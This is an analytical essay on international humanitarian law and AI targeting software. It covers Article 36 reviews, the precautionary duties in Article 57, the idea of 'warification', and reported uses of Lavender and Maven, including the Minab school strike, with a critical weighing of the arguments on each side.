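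Klonowska is less hopeful about testing. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), she said that updated AI systems usually cannot be tested adequately, and that a small change to the code can have big consequences. She had told Cakmak that even a system that did well in every test may fail when the enemy changes tactics. It is unclear who would review an update made at the front. Buchan accepts that a commander may legally conduct a review with a legal adviser, but doubts that they would always have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system.

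### From the review to the attack

Buchan cites Klonowska's article and agrees with her about targeting software, but he relies on McClelland's definition rather than her four criteria. He concludes that the targeting programs Israel reportedly used in Gaza are means of warfare, even though people made the final decisions. He reads Klonowska as implying that such systems can be means of warfare but basing her conclusion on the view that they are at least methods of warfare.

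Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Article 36. He starts from the duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target. In his view, this duty applies well before an officer sees a name on a screen. He thinks it covers decisions about which groups are lawful targets, whether to use software or human analysts, and which features the software uses to identify members of a group.

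These features are often only proxies for being a lawful target. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, and a uniform is good evidence that they do. Where fighters wear no uniform, a program may have to combine many weak signs. Wolf imagines a case in which 99% of the people who show every sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. If the army also accepts people who show 90% of the signs, it will find more fighters but also wrongly flag more civilians.

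Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose a better set of signs would halve the errors but slow the work. If 20 percent of the people flagged are civilians, the change spares 100 civilians per 1,000 people flagged, assuming that operators would have caught none of the errors. If only 1 percent are civilians, it spares five, and the army has a better case for refusing the delay. The army has to know its error rate to make this comparison, and establishing that rate is the first precaution Wolf proposes at this stage.

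A legal review would need much the same information, so a state that rejects Klonowska's reading of Article 36 may still have to test its ranking program to comply with Article 57. That makes her question less important, but Article 36 still has an advantage. A ministry that reviews the software before buying it can refuse to buy it if the company won't explain it, while the people planning an attack have little power to demand an explanation. Buchan adds that the ministry must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's.

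Klonowska's work has moved in the same direction as Wolf's. She defended her doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (Klonowska, 2026), at the University of Amsterdam in March 2026. Michael Schmitt, the Yearbook's former general editor, was on the committee. The thesis draws on 16 interviews, mostly with people in or close to the American and Dutch armed forces and NATO. Article 36 does not appear in any of its chapter or section titles. Its central idea is that engineers and soldiers constantly modify and retrain these systems, sometimes at the front, and that this "tinkering" also changes what commanders regard as reasonable in an attack.

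In her Yearbook article, Klonowska wanted states to examine an item carefully before deploying it. The thesis describes systems that are never finished. This may make review more necessary, but a single review before deployment can achieve less than the article suggests.

The thesis places more responsibility on commanders, who should rely on a system only when this is reasonable in the particular situation. For example, Klonowska warns that the confidence score software attaches to an output does not translate directly into the legal concept of doubt. She found that armed forces were experimenting with preset thresholds so that users would reject the system less often, which is a poor way to decide when a person's status is no longer in doubt. Commanders may also have only minutes to decide, too little time to test a model, so their judgement can supplement an earlier review but not replace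 it.

Klonowska, now at Sciences Po in Paris, became managing director in 2025 of a project to write a manual on the international law that applies to AI in warfare. The project's experts could use the manual to propose how broadly Article 36 applies.

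## 2026: AI in targeting and the stretching of legal rules

Klonowska wanted lawyers to examine targeting software before armies use it. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett are more worried about what happens to the law once armies do. Their article is in volume 27, which covers IHL "under pressure" from the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. In T.M.C. Asser Press' call for papers, the editors defined pressure as anything that fundamentally challenges the common understanding of a rule or casts doubt on whether the rule can work. They added that new technology can create such pressure even if nobody has abused the law.

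T.M.C. Asser Press' *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law, Volume 27, 2024* (2025) gives December 2025 as the publication date. The Asser Institute announced the volume on 21 May 2026 in *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law 2024* (2026). Between those dates, on 28 February, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Dorsey, who teaches law at Utrecht and was once the Yearbook's editorial assistant, and Moffett, a professor at Queen's University Belfast, applied their argument to that war in the Lieber Institute blog post *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026).

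### Warification and lawfare

Dorsey and Moffett turned "war" into a verb, "to warify", and coined "warification" for a process in which the parties to a conflict press for interpretations of the law that distort its original purpose, so that activities, places and technologies outside war come to be treated as part of it. Lawfare, by contrast, is the use of law to gain a strategic or operational advantage. A government that goes to court to stop its enemy's arms shipments is engaging in lawfare, but it leaves the rules unchanged. If the same government decides that any house where a suspected fighter once slept is a military objective, it has stretched a rule, and other armies can copy that interpretation.

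An army can attack more targets without stretching the legal rule. Civilian objects have always become military objectives when fighters use them, so if software finds 500 rocket trucks that analysts would have missed, the army can attack more trucks under the same rule. The rule has stretched only if the army also starts attacking trucks because they move unusually. Dorsey and Moffett have this looser test in mind, since they mention vehicles with "anomalous" movement. But they also rely on the number of targets a system produces, and one cannot tell from that number whether an army is finding more lawful targets or lowering its standard.

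### From a longer list to a weaker check

American forces plan attacks in a cycle of six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing the available weapons, assigning forces, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Dorsey (2025) reports that armies are adding AI mainly to target development, weapons analysis and the attack itself.

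The problem starts when a program nominates more targets than officers have time to verify. Suppose ten officers each need half an hour to verify a target, so that together they can verify 20 an hour. If a program nominates 200 an hour, they can leave 180 of them alone or spend three minutes on each of the 200. The law allows them to leave the 180 alone, but Dorsey and Moffett expect commanders who value tempo to choose the three-minute checks.

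An officer with three minutes can do little more than look at what the program displays. When software flags somebody's daily routine as suspicious, the officer starts from suspicion and has to find a reason to drop it. Psychologists call undue trust in a machine's output automation bias, and the opacity of neural networks makes it worse. Dorsey adds that people who rely on such systems may lose the skill to work without them, and cites a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI. The worry is reasonable, although this evidence comes from medicine rather than the military.

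The last step concerns the order in which people apply the rules. US forces used to set "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, explains that the values determined who had to approve a strike, never whether it was lawful. Dorsey replies that a number still anchors people's judgement.

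Suppose the limit is ten civilian deaths and the software predicts five. The officer asks whether five is excessive for this target, decides it isn't and approves the strike. The separate duty to take precautions also requires asking whether waiting an hour would prevent those deaths, but nobody has done so. Dorsey therefore treats proportionality as a final safeguard, for the harm that remains after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution.

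This is the strongest legal point in the argument, because it identifies a specific duty that people skip. It is also the point that depends least on AI. Dorsey traces the habit of turning such judgements into numbers to the Vietnam War. A commander with a paper table of casualty estimates can make the same mistake, though on this account AI makes it faster and more common.

### A precise strike on the wrong target

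In August 2021 an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul, believing that the car held explosives. The missile killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The strike was precise in the engineering sense, because the missile hit the car the crew had aimed at, but the car was not a lawful target.

Precision in this sense describes the weapon, while distinction depends on what the attackers know about the object. An attack based on a mistake is not always unlawful. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed the Kabul strike on confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war. Accepting that finding depends on whether the crew could feasibly have checked more.

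Dorsey and Moffett ask why civilian harm remains so high if AI makes attacks more precise. Both can be true if the number of attacks also grows. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes a week and misidentifies the target in 10 percent of them. It then adopts software that cuts the error rate to 3 percent and lets it make 1,000 strikes a week. Mistaken strikes rise from 10 a week to 30. Dorsey and Moffett call precision a "misleading metric" if violence grows in scope and frequency. The figures here are invented, so they illustrate how that can happen but are not evidence that it has.

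### What is known about Gaza and Iran

Most of what the public knows about the Israeli program Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although a check of a sample had found errors in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

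The same sources said that the army had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, people set that limit, and the software made it practical to apply to thousands of names. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from a case study of Gaza that such systems are increasingly used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may displace meaningful human involvement. They write cautiously of "reported use". The allegations are detailed and consistent with one another, but outsiders lack the military records needed to check them.

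Nobody disputes that the United States uses Project Maven, which began as a tool to help analysts get through drone footage. According to Dorsey and Moffett, it now covers the whole targeting cycle. For Iran, they cite around 1,700 reported civilian deaths and a claim by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Both target figures may be right, since an army need not attack every target it generates. Neither shows how many of the 1,700 people died in strikes that software had proposed, or how many would have died in a slower campaign.

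The worst single incident was in the town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds on the first day of the war. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Commentators soon connected the strike with AI. Three and a half weeks after the strike, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quoted a Ukrainian drone developer who, as an outsider, interpreted it as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

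Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, claimed more in the headline than the article supports. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dorsey and Moffett write only that incomplete, biased or outdated data may be part of the cause.

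The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published the result. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, states that an independent investigation began in March and mentions interviews with service members involved. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November. The public therefore does not know whether a program put the school on a target list, whether the screen showed the age of the imagery, or how long anyone looked at it.

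### The case for the software

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) note in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that supporters of military AI expect it to make operations more accurate and improve compliance with IHL. A program could compare every proposed target with a list of schools and hospitals, warn that the latest image is several years old, and count the people in that morning's footage. It could do this at any hour, and as thoroughly for the two-hundredth target as for the first. These checks would help an attacker meet the duty to verify targets.

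Speed could also help. If software sorts a day's footage in minutes, a commander can spend the hours saved checking the few targets that matter. In *Algorithms of war* (2023), ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds were already looking critically at what such claims mean for civilians. Commanders still decide whether to use the time for checking or to rush.

Human analysts make the same errors without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, told Congress that the agency had picked the wrong building and that its databases did not show the embassy's new address. If old data turns out to be the main cause of the Minab strike, newer images and more analysts might do more to prevent another one than removing the software. A defender of Dorsey and Moffett could answer that people are less likely to ask how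 old an image is when a program produces results quickly and the results look certain. Only the findings, which have not been released, could show which explanation is right for Minab.

Existing law may also be enough. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds, when ten more minutes of checking were feasible, already breaks Article 57. Wolf likewise applies existing duties of precaution to the software. Dorsey and Moffett do not call for a ban. They agree that the principles of IHL remain relevant, but doubt whether armies will apply them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends common good practices on testing, legal reviews, auditing and review after an attack, and states could adopt these without a new treaty.

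According to the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation*, Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock question the habit of asking whether humans or machines perform better. Their doubt seems justified for precautions, because an attacker has to do what is feasible. A commander who could have used a program and an analyst together is not excused just because the program outperforms the average analyst.

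Tobias Vestner also thinks that AI is changing the law, but describes the change in less alarming terms. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) describes how AI makes the looser parts of targeting law more mechanical and more objective. This is partly welcome, because two commanders with the same facts ought to reach similar decisions. But if a standard is set too low, it will then be too low in every attack.

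### Can software understand context?

Dorsey and Moffett call AI systems "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that recombine human language by probability without understanding the situation. Woodcock was more careful in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), where she concluded that such systems "currently" lack the capacity for the judgements that proportionality requires. Dorsey predicts that they will always lack it.

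The parrot label no longer fits the strongest general-purpose models. By late 2026 they were proving new theorems and working for hours on unfamiliar software, and they can explain why a playground next to a barracks matters. The technology has changed so much in three years that it is risky to say "always" about it. Still, models do best where somebody can check the answer, and nobody can check a proportionality judgment that way. Their results are also weak evidence about Maven or Lavender, whose error rates are not public.

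Judging context also depends partly on the information available. If a school is missing from the map and photographs, neither a model nor an analyst can identify it from them. The argument against delegating these decisions would be stronger if it relied, as part of Brenneke's did, on the fact that Article 57 assigns its duties to people.

### Legitimacy as a remedy

The title of the Yearbook article refers to restoring balance "through the legitimacy of military operations", which is a wider test than legality. In their post, Dorsey and Moffett want people to ask both whether a given strike is legal and whether the conditions that made it possible are justifiable. For example, does the software lower the threshold for using force, and does the pace leave time for verification? A lawyer who clears strikes one at a time may never have to consider these questions.

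On its own, the idea is vague. Governments usually think their own wars are legitimate, and "legitimate" is harder for a court to apply than "feasible" or even "excessive". Dorsey's Red Cross article is more practical. She observes that some armed forces now see reducing civilian harm as part of an operation's legitimacy, and she proposes building in pauses so that people have time to challenge a recommendation. She also wants armies to compare the harm they expected with the harm they caused. If a program predicts two deaths per strike and investigators keep finding six, commanders have to stop trusting its estimates.

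That comparison requires reliable facts about what happened on the ground. Facts in IHL are the theme of volume 28, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether it contains work on AI. According to the Yearbook's Bluesky feed, abstracts were due by 13 June 2025, more than eight months before the missiles hit Minab. T.M.C. Asser Press plans to publish volume 29, with its review of 2026, at the end of 2027.
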